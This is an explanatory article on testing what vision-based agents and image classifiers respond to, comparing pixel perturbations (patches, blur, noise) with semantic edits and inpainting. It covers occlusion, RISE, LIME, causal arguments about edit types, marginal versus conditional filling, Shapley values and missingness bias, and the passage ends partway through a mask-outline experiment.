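# Pixel perturbation and semantic editing as tests of what vision-based agents respond to

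## Finding what an agent responds to by changing its image

A vision-based agent is a system that chooses its actions based on images. Examples include programs that play video games from the screen, driving models that turn camera frames into steering and braking, robot controllers, and web agents that work from screenshots of pages. An agent's policy is the function that maps its inputs to actions or action probabilities. *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents* (Huber, Limmer and André, 2021) describes a game-playing agent's policy as a map from an image, $H$ pixels high and $W$ pixels wide with $c$ colour channels, to a list of $m$ numbers, one for each possible action.

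The policy is usually a neural network, and researchers can't tell by reading its weights which part of an image led to a particular action. Instead, they change the image, run the agent on the changed version and compare the two outputs. Each deliberate change is called an intervention. Some interventions are pixel perturbations, which overwrite pixels with something such as a black rectangle, blur or random noise, whether or not a real scene could look that way. Others are semantic edits, which realistically change something meaningful in the scene, such as an object's presence, colour or position.

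It matters which part of an image a system responds to, because it can produce the right output from the wrong part. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) deliberately trained such a system, a classifier to tell wolves from huskies, on 20 photographs chosen so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. On 60 further photographs, its output was "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom, whatever the animal's colour or pose. They then showed 27 people ten of its predictions, eight of them correct. Ten people trusted the classifier, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. After seeing explanations that marked the image regions behind the predictions, three trusted it and 25 mentioned snow. A driving model could similarly brake in response to a painted crossing rather than the person walking over it, and it would still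 do well on test routes where people keep to the crossings.

Human judgement of which region should matter is a poor substitute for testing by changing the image. In *RISE*, Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018) give the example of a photograph of a car on a road, which a network might label "car" partly because of the road. A map that marks the road would then be correct, but it would score lower when compared with a box that a person had drawn around the car.

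### The general recipe

Let $I$ be the original image, $R$ a region of it, and $f(I)$ the output under study, for instance the score of the action that the agent chose. The researcher makes a second image $I'$ that differs from $I$ only inside $R$, runs the agent again, and assigns the difference to the region:

$$S(R) = f(I) - f(I')$$

A positive value means that the original content of $R$ raised the score relative to whatever replaced it, and a negative value means that it lowered the score. Repeating this for regions all over the image gives an attribution map, also called a saliency map, which is an image-shaped array of scores for how much each region contributed to the output. Fleuret notes in his lecture slides, *Visualizing the processing in the input*, that this requires one run of the model for each region.

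It helps to write the change itself as a formula. Let $m$ be a mask with the value 1 at pixels to keep and 0 at pixels to replace, and let $A$ be some alternative image of the same size. Then

$$I' = m \odot I + (1 - m) \odot A$$

where $\odot$ multiplies pixel by pixel. The mask fixes where the change happens and $A$ fixes what goes there instead.

Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Feature Removal Is A Unifying Principle For Model Explanation Methods*, showed that 26 published explanation methods all remove parts of the input and measure the effect on an output. The methods differ only in how they remove the parts, which output they measure, and how they summarize the results as a score for each part. In a longer version, *Explaining by Removing* (2020), they trace the logic to John Stuart Mill's method of difference, which compares two cases that are alike in every respect but one. Most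 models need a complete input, so a researcher can't simply leave out a region of an image, and no pixel value, including black, stands for missing content.

The choice of $f$ also matters for agents. Many game-playing agents output q-values, which estimate the future reward after each action. As Huber and colleagues point out, a q-value reflects both how good the situation is and how good the action is. If blanking out the score display lowers every action's q-value by the same amount, the map will mark the display as important even though the agent's choice has not changed. Subtracting the value of the situation from the q-value leaves the action's advantage, and a map computed from the advantage would show nothing there. One can also compare all the action outputs at once, as the blur method for Atari agents does.

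### What to put in the region's place

The simplest way to fill the region is with a constant colour, commonly black, mid-grey or the average colour of the image. This removes everything inside the region but adds a shape with sharp edges. Petsiuk and colleagues describe the same risk when parts of a photograph are uncovered on a plain canvas. If the uncovered part is oval, a classifier may well label the picture "balloon".

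Blur replaces each pixel with a weighted average of its neighbours. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, used a Gaussian filter with a standard deviation of up to 10 pixels, enough to blur an image heavily. Blur adds no hard edges, but it removes only fine detail. Covert and colleagues remark that large, smooth objects such as mountains survive it, so the output still depends on the region that was meant to be removed. Petsiuk and colleagues found blur of little use for deleting small areas, because a good classifier can usually infer the missing detail from the surroundings and the faint coarse pattern that remains. A wider filter removes more, but *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks* (2022), discussing the trade-off between removing information and introducing artefacts, notes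 that a very wide one makes the image look much like a constant colour.

Noise gives every pixel in the region an independent random value. It destroys the content about as thoroughly as a constant patch does, but leaves a speckled texture. Fong and Vedaldi found that noise and constant colour triggered odd behaviour in networks more easily than blur did, because both can create sharp colour contrasts.

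Recolouring changes an object's hue but keeps its outline and texture. It tests for dependence on colour, which removing parts of the image can miss entirely. Ribeiro and colleagues mention a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". A list of present and absent regions cannot explain that model's behaviour, because the tone covers the whole picture.

An edit can also remove an object and leave a plausible scene. This is easy in a game with a plain background. Huber and colleagues note that black is close to the background colour in most Atari games, so a black patch there acts much like deleting whatever it covers. A black patch on a photograph of a street doesn't have this effect, so the usual tool for photographs is inpainting, in which a generative model fills the hole with content that fits the surroundings. *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative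 models* (2019) takes existing methods and replaces their grey filling with a generated one, but otherwise leaves them unchanged.

A single inpainted picture is one guess about what might have been there. In principle one could average the model's output over all the fillings that are plausible given the visible pixels:

$$F(x_S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(X) \mid X_S = x_S\right]$$

Here $x_S$ is the pixels that remain visible and $X$ is a random image that agrees with them. Covert and colleagues argue in the longer paper that this is the only way to remove inputs that is consistent with the standard axioms of probability. They also concede that it is hard to compute, and in practice methods approximate it.

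Finally, a realistic edit can keep the object in the scene but change one of its attributes or its position. The pedestrian might carry an umbrella, or stand on the pavement instead of in the road. An edit is semantics-preserving if it leaves the concept under test unchanged, and an agent that relies on that concept should then respond as before. If the concept is "a person in the road", changing the person's coat is semantics-preserving, but moving the person to the pavement is not.

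Fong and Vedaldi point out that what an explanation means depends largely on what it means to vary the input in the chosen way. Whether one of these changes can support a causal claim about a concept depends on what else it disturbs.

### Which regions to change

The tester must also choose a mask, which determines the pixels to be filled. The oldest procedure, known as occlusion or occlusion sensitivity, slides a patch across the image. Zeiler and Fergus, in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks* (2013), moved a grey square over photographs and plotted the probability of the correct class against the square's position. In a picture of a Pomeranian with a tennis ball, the probability of "pomeranian" dropped sharply when the square covered the dog's face, and "tennis ball" became the most probable label. Petsiuk and colleagues, who ran the method for comparison, moved a square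 of 64 by 64 pixels in steps of 8 pixels over images of 224 by 224. If the square stays inside the frame, it has 21 positions in each direction, so each image requires 441 runs of the model.

Occlusion hides one place at a time, so it can miss redundant evidence. If either of two stop signs is enough to make a car brake, covering one of them changes nothing, and neither shows up on the map. Ribeiro and colleagues found the same problem in text classification. A procedure that removed one feature at a time did badly at recovering the features that decision trees used, because changing a single feature often had no effect on the prediction.

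RISE (Randomized Input Sampling for Explanation) hides many places at once. Petsiuk and colleagues draw a grid of 7 by 7 cells, set each cell to 1 or 0 with equal probability, enlarge the grid smoothly to slightly more than the size of the image, and crop it at a random offset. They multiply the image by the resulting mask, which darkens about half of it, and record the model's score. They do this 4,000 or 8,000 times per image, depending on the network. The importance of a pixel $\lambda$ is then the average score over the masks $M$ that leave it visible:

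$$S(\lambda) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(I \odot M) \mid M(\lambda) = 1\right]$$

The grid is coarse because switching single pixels on and off can disrupt a network's output with tiny changes and would make the number of possible masks enormous.

A pixel's RISE score is an average rather than a difference, so even a pixel with no influence scores above zero. The difference can still be recovered. If $a$ is the average score when the pixel is visible, $b$ is the average when it is hidden, and $p$ is the probability that it is visible, then the average over all masks is $pa + (1-p)b$, and $a$ exceeds this by $(1-p)(a-b)$. With $p = 0.5$, a pixel's RISE score is therefore the overall average plus half the effect of showing it. (This treats each pixel as either fully visible or fully hidden, which is only approximately true of smoothed masks.) The method's drawbacks are the computation it needs and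 some noise in the maps from using a limited sample of masks.

LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), the method behind the wolf and husky experiment, works with superpixels, which are patches of neighbouring pixels that look alike. It greys out random sets of them, runs the model on each altered image $z$, and fits a linear model that predicts the score from the list $z'$ of which superpixels are present. The fit chooses weights $w$ to make

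$$\sum_{z} \pi(z)\left(f(z) - w \cdot z'\right)^2$$

small, where $\pi(z)$ gives more say to images that stay close to the original. The weight of a superpixel is its importance, and LIME keeps only a handful of non-zero weights so that a person can take in the result. In the authors' implementation the defaults are 50 superpixels and 1,000 altered images, according to *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*.

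LIME's regions follow the outlines of objects better than squares do if the segmentation is good. *Effect of Superpixel Aggregation on Explanations in LIME* (2019) treats the segmentation step as crucial for this reason, and Petsiuk and colleagues object that superpixels may not capture the right regions. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that LIME's linear fit cannot describe the model faithfully if the model is strongly non-linear even near the original image.

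Occlusion, RISE and LIME need only the model's inputs and outputs. *Explaining What Machines See* (2025) calls this the primary advantage of RISE, and it is why all three methods work on agents with little change from how they work on classifiers. Fong and Vedaldi's method searches for the smallest mask that makes the score drop sharply, which also requires the model's gradients, the rates at which the score changes with each pixel.

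### A worked example

In a made-up example, a driving model receives a camera frame showing a pedestrian on the road ahead and gives braking a score of 0.90. An engineer changes the pedestrian in four ways, one at a time, and runs the model on each altered frame.

| Change | Braking score | Importance | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black patch over the pedestrian | 0.85 | 0.05 | How much does the score fall when a black rectangle hides the pedestrian? |
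| Blur over the pedestrian | 0.60 | 0.30 | How much does it fall when the fine detail of the figure is gone? |
| Road inpainted over the pedestrian | 0.10 | 0.80 | How much lower would it be if the road there were empty? |
| Coat recoloured | 0.88 | 0.02 | How much does it depend on the colour of the coat? |

All four importances come from the same subtraction, and the largest is forty times the smallest. None of them is a miscalculation.

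The black patch gives the most misleading number if one reads it as the pedestrian's importance. If the patch covers the whole figure, including the shadow, the altered frame is identical to an empty road with a black rectangle on it. The empty road alone scores 0.10 in the inpainted frame, so adding the rectangle raises the score to 0.85, perhaps because a dark upright block in the lane resembles an obstacle. Removing the pedestrian lowers the score by 0.80 and adding the rectangle raises it by 0.75, so the measured drop is only 0.05. If the same patch placed over a traffic light lowered the score by 0.10, the finished map would rank the traffic light as twice as important as the pedestrian.

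The effects of blur are harder to separate. Blurring leaves a person-sized smudge on the road, and the score of 0.60 could come from what remains of the pedestrian, from the smudge as a strange object, or from both. The engineer can conclude little more than that detail matters to this model.

The inpainted frame comes closest to testing what most people mean when they ask whether the model brakes for the pedestrian. Its score of 0.80 is reliable only if the inpainting is good. A leftover shadow could keep the score high, and badly filled asphalt could raise or lower it.

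The recolouring result is consistent with the inpainting result. The model's braking depends heavily on whether someone is there and hardly at all on this change of coat colour. An engineer who had tried only the new coat, and read 0.02 as the importance of the whole region, would have wrongly concluded that the person barely affects braking. It would also be a mistake to conclude that coat colour never matters, since one new colour in one frame does not rule out trouble with a dark coat at night.

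The result also depends on whether the engineer measures the score or the action. If the car brakes whenever the score is above 0.50, it brakes in the original frame and in all four altered frames except the one with the inpainted road.

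## The causal argument about what each kind of edit can show

The black rectangle and the inpainted road in the example above both removed the pedestrian from the frame, but they gave importances of 0.05 and 0.80. A causal graph, a diagram with arrows running from causes to effects, helps explain such gaps by showing where in the system each edit happens. Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019), in *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, drew one for agents that play Atari games and used it to argue that attribution maps can't be trusted as explanations of what an agent has learned.

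### The causal graph

An Atari game keeps a record of its current state, such as the positions of the ball, the paddle and the remaining bricks. A function $F$ draws the screen from that state. The agent's network takes the pixels and computes a score for each action, and the action it selects then changes the state. Writing $s$ for the state, $I$ for the image and $f$ for the network, one step looks like this:

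$$s \xrightarrow{\;F\;} I \xrightarrow{\;f\;} f(I) \longrightarrow \text{action}$$

For a car or a robot, the state is the arrangement of things in front of the camera, and $F$ is the physics of light, lens and sensor. The state can affect the agent's choice only through the pixels.

Normally the pixels have a single cause, the state $s$, which image formation $F$ turns into a picture. A patch adds a second cause, the researcher's mask, so the altered image is partly $F(s)$ and partly filling. In a state edit, the researcher changes $s$ to $s'$ and runs the network on $F(s')$. Because image formation is intact, anything that normally changes along with the edited object changes here too. For example, deleting a pedestrian from a driving simulator also removes the pedestrian's shadow and reflection in a shop window, while a patch over the pedestrian may leave both.

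Edited photographs fall between state edits and pixel patches. Nobody can change the street as it was when the camera took the picture, so an inpainting model overwrites pixels, as a patch does, but it is meant to produce an image that $F$ could have produced from another state. If it succeeds, the network receives the same input as it would after a state edit and gives the same output.

### Three classes of edit

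Atrey and colleagues sort edits by what changes besides the pixels.

| Class | Does the state change? | Does the concept under test change? | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distortion | No | No | Noise added to an image to fool a classifier |
| Semantics-preserving | Yes | No | Reflecting the scene across a line of symmetry |
| Fat-hand | Yes | Yes | Moving the player's character to a new position |

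The term "fat-hand" comes from the literature on causal modelling. It describes an intervention that is meant to change one thing but also changes other relevant things.

An edit's class depends on the concept in question. Mirroring a game screen preserves the distance between ball and paddle, but not whether the ball is on the left. The table also has no row for a clean, deliberate change to the concept itself, such as deleting only the pedestrian to see whether the car still brakes. Like a fat-hand edit, this changes both the state and the concept, but it has no unintended side effects.

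It is more useful to treat an edit to a captured frame as a distortion only if no state $s'$ exists for which $F(s')$ equals the edited image. Read literally, the table makes every such edit a distortion, because painting on a picture never changes the game or the street. Under the narrower test, a black or grey mask on a photograph is still nearly always a distortion. Masks on Atari frames are harder to classify, because one method finds an object on the screen and paints over it in the background colour, which can amount to deleting it. Atrey and colleagues acknowledge that such object-based masks might be semantics-preserving or fat-hand edits.

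Blurring a small disc in a sharp image is a distortion, but blurring the whole frame may not be, since an out-of-focus camera produces a similar image. Recolouring can preserve a concept, change it or distort the image. Changing the colour of a pedestrian's coat preserves the concept "a person in the road". Turning a red traffic light green changes the concept that a driving test is most likely to be about. Painting a pedestrian flat magenta, with no shading, is a distortion because no camera on a real street would produce that image.

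Removing an object is the clean, deliberate change described above if nothing else relevant changes with it, but this is hard to arrange. Deleting a parked lorry, for example, also uncovers the road behind it, so the car can see further. Even a perfect simulator can't avoid this, because an opaque object always hides something.

### The argument, premise by premise

The case against pixel perturbation, and for semantic edits, can be set out in four steps:

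1. The claims that people want to support with attribution maps are about objects and events, such as "the agent avoids nearby enemies".
2. A patched image matches no state of the world.
3. Training does not constrain the network's output on such images.
4. A map computed from patched images therefore does not support the claims.

There is good evidence that people use attribution maps to make claims about objects and events. Atrey and colleagues reviewed 90 papers and found that 11 of them made a total of 46 claims about agents based on these maps. Forty of the claims proposed an explanation of the agent's behaviour. According to one, an agent in a racing game recognised the time of day from the background colour and prepared for a new race. Some other uses concern pixels. For example, an engineer may want to know whether mud on the lens will disrupt a car's driving, and a patch is a sensible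 test of that.

Most patched photographs match no possible state, but some pixel edits produce images that do. Atrey and colleagues acknowledge that they could have repainted pixels to make one of their sets of state edits, which moved bricks and other objects around the screen in Breakout. So the choice of tool doesn't determine whether an edit can support a claim. The edited image has to match the particular state that the claim is about. The black rectangle in the earlier example may have looked like a dark box on the road, which is a possible scene but not the empty road that the engineer had in mind.

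The premise about training carries most of the weight, and Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, give a general argument for it. Suppose that $d$ underlying variables generate an input with $n$ features, where $d$ is smaller than $n$. Leaving noise aside, real inputs then fill only a $d$-dimensional surface, the data manifold, and satisfy $n - d$ equations of the form $\Psi_k(x) = 0$. Now take any model $f$ and add a multiple of one of these expressions to it:

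$$\tilde f(x) = f(x) + c\,\Psi_k(x)$$

On every real input the added term is zero, so the two models agree and fit the training data equally well. On a patched input $\Psi_k$ is generally not zero, and because $c$ can be any number, the two outputs can differ by any amount. Two driving models could therefore brake identically in every real street and still have quite different maps.

Frye and colleagues produced such a pair with census records of about 49,000 people. They trained a network to predict whether a person earned more than $50,000 a year, then trained it further with a penalty for responding to changes in the entry for sex. The two networks made the same prediction for over 98.5% of the records. When they removed features by splicing in values from other people's records, sex had zero importance in the retrained network. When the replacement values fitted the rest of the record,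 the explanations for the two networks were similar.

In another experiment, they knew the correct explanation in advance. They generated 10,000 artificial data points with 20 features each. In normal points, all 20 features were noisy readings of the same hidden bit, and in outliers, the first five were readings of the opposite bit. A detector found every outlier, so a correct explanation should give those five features the highest scores. Explanations based on spliced data failed this test in a quarter of cases at the lowest noise level and in two-thirds at the highest, because splicing mixed readings of opposite bits and so created new outliers. This is a hard case for splicing, since the detector's whole task is to detect features that don't belong together. But a driving model also has to detect odd scenes, and patching a scene makes it odd.

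The premise does not hold for a network that has learned during training that a certain filling means "missing". Covert and colleagues discuss models trained with random features blanked out throughout, so that the models treat the blank value as absence. For an agent trained this way, a patch of the right colour is a familiar input. Even when training does not determine the output, the output need not be erratic, and a network may well respond to a grey square much as it would to an empty patch of road.

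The argument therefore supports only the modest conclusion that a map made with patches is not enough to establish a claim about objects. The claim may still be true, and the map may still help find regions to test. The direct evidence for or against the claim is the difference between the outputs for two states, $f(F(s)) - f(F(s'))$. Experiments are needed to determine how closely patches approximate this difference.

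### What a patch does measure

One objection is that the response to a patch is still a fact about the network. Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, put this in causal terms by separating the true features of an object from the inputs that a program receives. The two are normally equal, but an experimenter can change the inputs without changing the object. To interpret the result, the experimenter needs to know only that the inputs cause the output, not how the object's features influence one another.

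From this point of view, a patch is a clean intervention, because the difference $f(I) - f(I')$ is exactly the effect of changing these pixels from their old values to the new ones. The mistake is to then label this difference "importance of the pedestrian". Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, call attributions of this kind "true to the model" because they credit only inputs that the model uses. They recommend such attributions for most work that aims to explain the model itself.

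The objection is right, but it limits the scope of Atrey and colleagues' argument and does not refute it. A black patch shows how the network treats black pixels in that place, which is worth knowing if black pixels might appear there, but most people who look at a map of a driving model want to know something else.

State edits also have a weakness, because they can produce states the agent never encountered in training. Keeping $F$ intact guarantees that the game or camera could produce the image, but the agent trains on only some such images. In Breakout, the score rises as bricks disappear, so a score of zero never appears beside a half-demolished wall in ordinary play, but an editor can create that combination. The formula with $\Psi_k$ then also applies to the relation between score and bricks. That relation held in every training image, so training did not determine what the network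 does when the relation is broken.

State edits keep an advantage where the edited state is unusual but possible. A car may one day face a pedestrian in a fox costume, and its response matters whether or not training prepared it for one. The advantage disappears if the state could never arise in play or in the world. Chen and colleagues suggest describing the input by underlying factors that vary independently and editing those, which would avoid this difficulty. Changing an independent factor gives a combination that could also have come up by chance in the training data. By this standard, coat colour is a good thing to edit in a street scene, since people in coats of every colour cross every kind of road. The score in Breakout is a poor choice because it does not vary independently of the rest of the game.

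Atrey and colleagues point out that an agent may divide up the scene quite differently from how the game program's variables do. An edit to one variable, such as an enemy's position, may then change several of the things the network responds to, or none of them.

### Removing a thing and preserving a concept

Some semantic edits remove something from the image to test whether the agent's decision depends on it. Others preserve a concept and change other features to test whether the decision depends only on that concept. If it does, the edit should not change the decision.

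A region can therefore be decisive even if a semantics-preserving edit to it has no effect. Let $c(I)$ be 1 if the image $I$ shows a person in the road and 0 if it does not, and suppose that a driving model uses nothing else, so that $f(I) = h(c(I))$. If the image shows a person, every edit that preserves the concept leaves $c$ at 1, so the output stays at $h(1)$ however many of the person's pixels change. Removing the person changes $c$ to 0 and the output to $h(0)$. The new coat and the inpainted road in the earlier example came close to this pattern. A map built from the coat edits would show no effect in the region that makes the car brake.

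A model that ignores the region would have the same blank map. Telling the two models apart requires both pixel perturbation and semantic editing.

| Output after removing the person | Output after recolouring the coat | What this is consistent with |
|---|---|---|
| Changes | Stays the same | The model responds to the person and ignores the coat's colour |
| Changes | Changes | The model responds at least partly to the colour |
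| Stays the same | Stays the same | The model ignores this region, or another cue is enough without it |
| Stays the same | Changes | The new colour has added a cue, for example a red shape like a stop sign |

Even the result in the top row does not prove that the model uses the concept "person", because it might respond to any upright shape of about that height. Replacing the person with a litter bin or a signpost would test this, since the edit keeps the shape but changes the concept. If the car brakes for the bin as it did for the person, "person in the road" was the wrong description of what it responds to, though braking for the bin may still be good driving.

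### Marginal and conditional filling

A removal also depends on how the new content relates to what is still visible. Suppose that a tester keeps the features in a set $S$ at their actual values $x_S$ and replaces the others, $X_{\bar S}$. Marginal filling draws the replacements from the data without regard to $x_S$:

$$v(S) = \mathbb{E}\left[f(x_S, X_{\bar S})\right]$$

One way to fill a removed image region is to cut the same region out of randomly chosen training images, paste each piece in and average the outputs. Conditional filling draws only replacements that fit the visible pixels, so $v(S)$ is the average output over plausible fillings, which Covert and colleagues favour. The two methods give the same result if the features are independent. A black patch is equivalent to neither, unless the pixels in that region are always black.

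An example from Janzing and colleagues shows how far the two can diverge. Take two binary features that are always equal, both 0 half of the time and both 1 the other half. The model is $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1$, so it never uses the second feature, and the input to explain is (1, 1). The average output depends on which features the tester leaves visible:

| Filling | Neither visible | Only $x_1$ | Only $x_2$ | Both |
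|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The two rows differ only where $x_2$ alone is visible. Marginal filling draws $x_1$ at random, so the output averages 0.5. Conditional filling sets $x_1$ to 1, because $x_2 = 1$ implies $x_1 = 1$, so the output is 1.

To turn such a table into one score per feature, Janzing and colleagues use the Shapley value, which comes from game theory and is a way to divide a team's earnings among its members. One reveals the features one at a time, notes how much the output rises at each step, and averages over all possible orders. With two features there are only two orders, so

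$$\phi_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[v(\{1\}) - v(\emptyset)\right] + \tfrac{1}{2}\left[v(\{1,2\}) - v(\{2\})\right]$$

and likewise for $\phi_2$ with the roles exchanged. Marginal filling gives $\phi_1 = \tfrac12(0.5) + \tfrac12(0.5) = 0.5$ and $\phi_2 = 0$. Conditional filling gives $\phi_1 = \tfrac12(0.5) + \tfrac12(0) = 0.25$, and $\phi_2$ comes to 0.25 as well. In both cases the scores add up to 0.5, which is the amount by which the output of 1 exceeds its average.

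Janzing and colleagues regard the 0.25 for an unused feature as an error and conclude that marginal filling is the right way to drop features. Frye and colleagues disagree, and the same example shows why. The model $2x_1 - x_2$ gives the same output as $x_1$ whenever the features are equal, so nobody could tell the two models apart by observing them in use. Marginal filling gives the features of $2x_1 - x_2$ scores of 1 and −0.5, because it runs the model on the inputs (0, 1) and (1, 0), which never occur. Conditional filling gives them 0.25 each, the same scores as for $x_1$.

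Chen and colleagues argue that the choice between marginal and conditional filling depends on the purpose, and they tested one case that favors each. With a model of loan defaults, they ranked each applicant's features by importance and then set them to their average values in that order. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking came from marginal filling. That result is nearly guaranteed, because in a linear model a feature's marginal score is exactly how much the output changes when the feature is set to its average. They also searched for the 40 genes, out of 1,000, that determined a simulated response to a drug. Conditional filling found more of them because it spread credit over genes that vary together, including some that the model had left out. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) still describes the choice as a source of controversy.

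The loan case is the closer parallel for vision-based agents, since the question is usually what this particular policy responds to. Conditional filling becomes less suited to that question as the policy gets better. Frye and colleagues prove that for a perfect model, the conditional average becomes the probability of the correct label given the visible features. The scores then describe how informative each feature is in the data, and they would be the same for every perfect model. For an excellent driving policy, conditional filling would map the regions from which one can predict good driving, even if the policy used only some of them.

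An inpainter approximates conditional filling and has the same weakness. Suppose that in the training data the car ahead always has its brake lights on when the traffic light is red, and that a driving model responds only to the brake lights. If an engineer masks the brake lights while a red traffic light is in view, a good inpainter may well paint them back on. If it does, the braking score doesn't change, and the map shows nothing at the brake lights. In the two-feature example, this corresponds to hiding $x_1$ and leaving $x_2$ visible, where conditional filling gives a drop of $1 - 1 = 0$. The Shapley value partly avoids this problem because it also includes the order in which $x_1$ comes first, which a test that removes one region at a time leaves out.

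A weaker inpainter could do better here. Covert and colleagues mention a method that predicts the missing pixels only from those bordering them, so a traffic light higher up in the frame would not affect the result. But this method would be more likely to leave a visible flaw. It is more reliable to specify the new content, for instance the same car with its brake lights off, than to let the inpainter generate it from context. The edited feature then conflicts with what the context suggests, as sometimes happens by chance with marginal filling, but the picture still looks like a real street.

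The engineer must still decide what should change along with the edited object. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) defines importance by intervening on features in the world and letting the consequences follow. If two features only share a common cause, the result is the same as with marginal filling, so switching off the brake lights should leave the traffic light red. But a pedestrian causes a shadow, so removing the pedestrian should remove the shadow too, which a state edit does automatically. With an inpainter, the engineer has to extend the mask to cover the shadow, because a shadow left on the road strongly suggests that someone is there, and the inpainter may put the person back.

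## Experiments on image classifiers with patches, blur and generated fillings

A network may respond sensibly to a patched image even though training does not determine its response. This is easiest to test on image classifiers, because each photograph has a known label and the classifier's output does not affect its next input. Most of the experiments below use ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, from dog breeds to crossword puzzles.

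### Missingness bias

In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) introduced the term missingness bias for the distortion in a model's output caused by how a tester marks a region as absent. They divided each of 10,000 ImageNet photographs into 16-by-16-pixel squares and removed more and more of them. One of their classifiers was ResNet-50, a convolutional network, which slides small filters across the picture. Such a network needs a picture without holes, so they painted the removed squares black.

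With half of the squares blacked out at random, the network's predictions shifted towards a few unrelated classes, such as maze, crossword puzzle and carton. The network labelled one photograph of a flatworm as a crossword puzzle, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling, depending on which squares were black. If the black squares only took information away, the predictions should get worse without drifting towards any particular label. A grid of scattered black squares looks like a crossword, so the network was responding to the pattern of the patches.

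Two further measurements make it unlikely that lost content explains the errors. Jain and colleagues found that the predictions changed quickly even when they blacked out the least relevant squares first. They also used WordNet, a database that arranges words by meaning, to score how similar the new labels were to the old ones, and found that the predictions were largely irrelevant to the photograph by the time a quarter of it was black.

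A common measure of the bias compares how often each label comes up before and after masking. If $p_c$ is the share of clean images that the model assigns to class $c$, and $q_c$ is the share of masked images, then the bias is

$$B = \sum_c q_c \log \frac{q_c}{p_c}$$

$B$ is zero when the shares are the same. If a model labels 50% of clean brain scans "healthy" and 90% of the masked ones, $B$ is about 0.37 with natural logarithms. $B$ doesn't reflect changes that cancel out. If masking changed as many predictions from "healthy" to "tumour" as from "tumour" to "healthy", $B$ would be zero even if many predictions had changed, so a tester also needs to count the flipped predictions.

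The bias also affects LIME, which fits its importance scores to the model's outputs on randomly masked images. Jain and colleagues computed LIME explanations with eight different filling colours and compared the top-ranked regions for each pair of colours. For ResNet-50, explanations with different colours agreed hardly more than random explanations did.

Jain and colleagues also tested whether an explanation was specific to the network it came from. For each photograph, they removed the regions that an explanation ranked highest and checked whether the prediction flipped. They compared the network's own explanation with one from the same architecture trained from a different random start, one from another architecture, and a random one. On ResNet-50, predictions flipped at about the same rate with all four. This could mean that the network's own explanation was no better than chance, or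 that black squares flip predictions wherever they are. The ResNet-50 result alone can't show which, because the researchers used masking both to make the explanations and to judge them.

### Leaving the region out

Researchers can remove a region from a vision transformer's input without filling it. The network cuts the image into squares and turns each into a token, a list of numbers that encodes the square's content and position. Because it processes the tokens as a set, it can run with some of them missing. Jain and colleagues dropped the tokens for the squares they wanted to remove from ViT-S, a transformer about as large as ResNet-50.

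Predictions no longer drifted towards mazes and crosswords. ViT-S kept its original prediction even with large parts of the image gone, and when the prediction did change, the new label was usually related to the old one. In the removal test, predictions flipped fastest when the removal followed the network's own LIME explanation, and next fastest when it followed the explanation from a network with the same architecture but a different random start. The explanations also no longer depended on the filling colour, but only because the method doesn't use one.

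The main comparison changes both the network and the method of removal, so some of the advantage of ViT-S may come from its architecture. Transformers tolerate black patches better than convolutional networks do. *Towards Improved Input Masking for Convolutional Neural Networks* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2022) cites earlier findings that some transformers keep up to 60% accuracy on ImageNet when 80% of the image is randomly blacked out. Token dropping can also remove only whole squares of a grid, which rarely match a pedestrian's outline.

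Balasubramanian and Feizi developed an equivalent for convolutional networks, which they call layer masking. The mask travels through the network together with the image. Before each layer, the method erases the hidden area and fills a narrow strip along its edge with averages of the neighbouring visible values, so that the filters don't respond to an abrupt border. After the layer, a cell counts as visible if any of the cells it was computed from was visible. For a layer $g$ with input $x$ and mask $m$,

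$$g_m(x, m) = \big(g(\mathrm{Pad}(x, m)),\; \mathrm{MaxPool}(m)\big)$$

where Pad fills the strip and MaxPool applies the rule for visibility. Near the end, where the network averages over the whole picture, the masked version averages over the visible cells only.

They tested the method on ResNet-50, without retraining, by removing 16 by 16 squares in three orders. The table gives accuracy averaged over all removal levels.

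| Removal method | Random order | Most salient first | Least salient first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black squares | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.582 |
| Grey squares | 0.240 | 0.374 | 0.621 |
| Layer masking | 0.577 | 0.484 | 0.703 |

In the rows for black and grey, removing random squares hurt the network more than removing the most salient ones, which should not happen if removal only takes information away. Balasubramanian and Feizi explain that salient squares tend to form a blob, while random squares form a maze. With layer masking, removing the salient squares hurts more, as expected, and ResNet-50 stays above 70% accuracy with half of the squares gone. These three rows are stronger evidence for missingness bias than the comparison with the transformer, because they all use the same network.

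Layer masking also improved LIME. On 512 photographs, the 20 squares that LIME ranked highest were greyed out, and a lower accuracy afterwards meant that those squares mattered more. Accuracy was 0.701 when LIME had used black squares, 0.609 with grey squares and 0.334 with layer masking. The test has the usual weakness of relying on grey patches itself, but this should favour explanations made with grey patches, and layer masking still did better.

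### What the outline of a mask reveals

A patch can hide every pixel of an object and still reveal the object by its shape. For example, if a tester blacks out a pair of sunglasses in a portrait along their exact outline, the black shape still looks like sunglasses.

Balasubramanian and Feizi tested how much such outlines help ResNet-50. They measured its accuracy with the labelled object masked along its outline, and again after cutting the mask into four quarters and moving each to the opposite corner. The broken mask covers the same area but no longer shows the object's shape, and it leaves parts of the object in view. A network that gains nothing from the outline should therefore do much better with the broken mask than with the whole one. If the outline helps the network identify the object, the gap is smaller.

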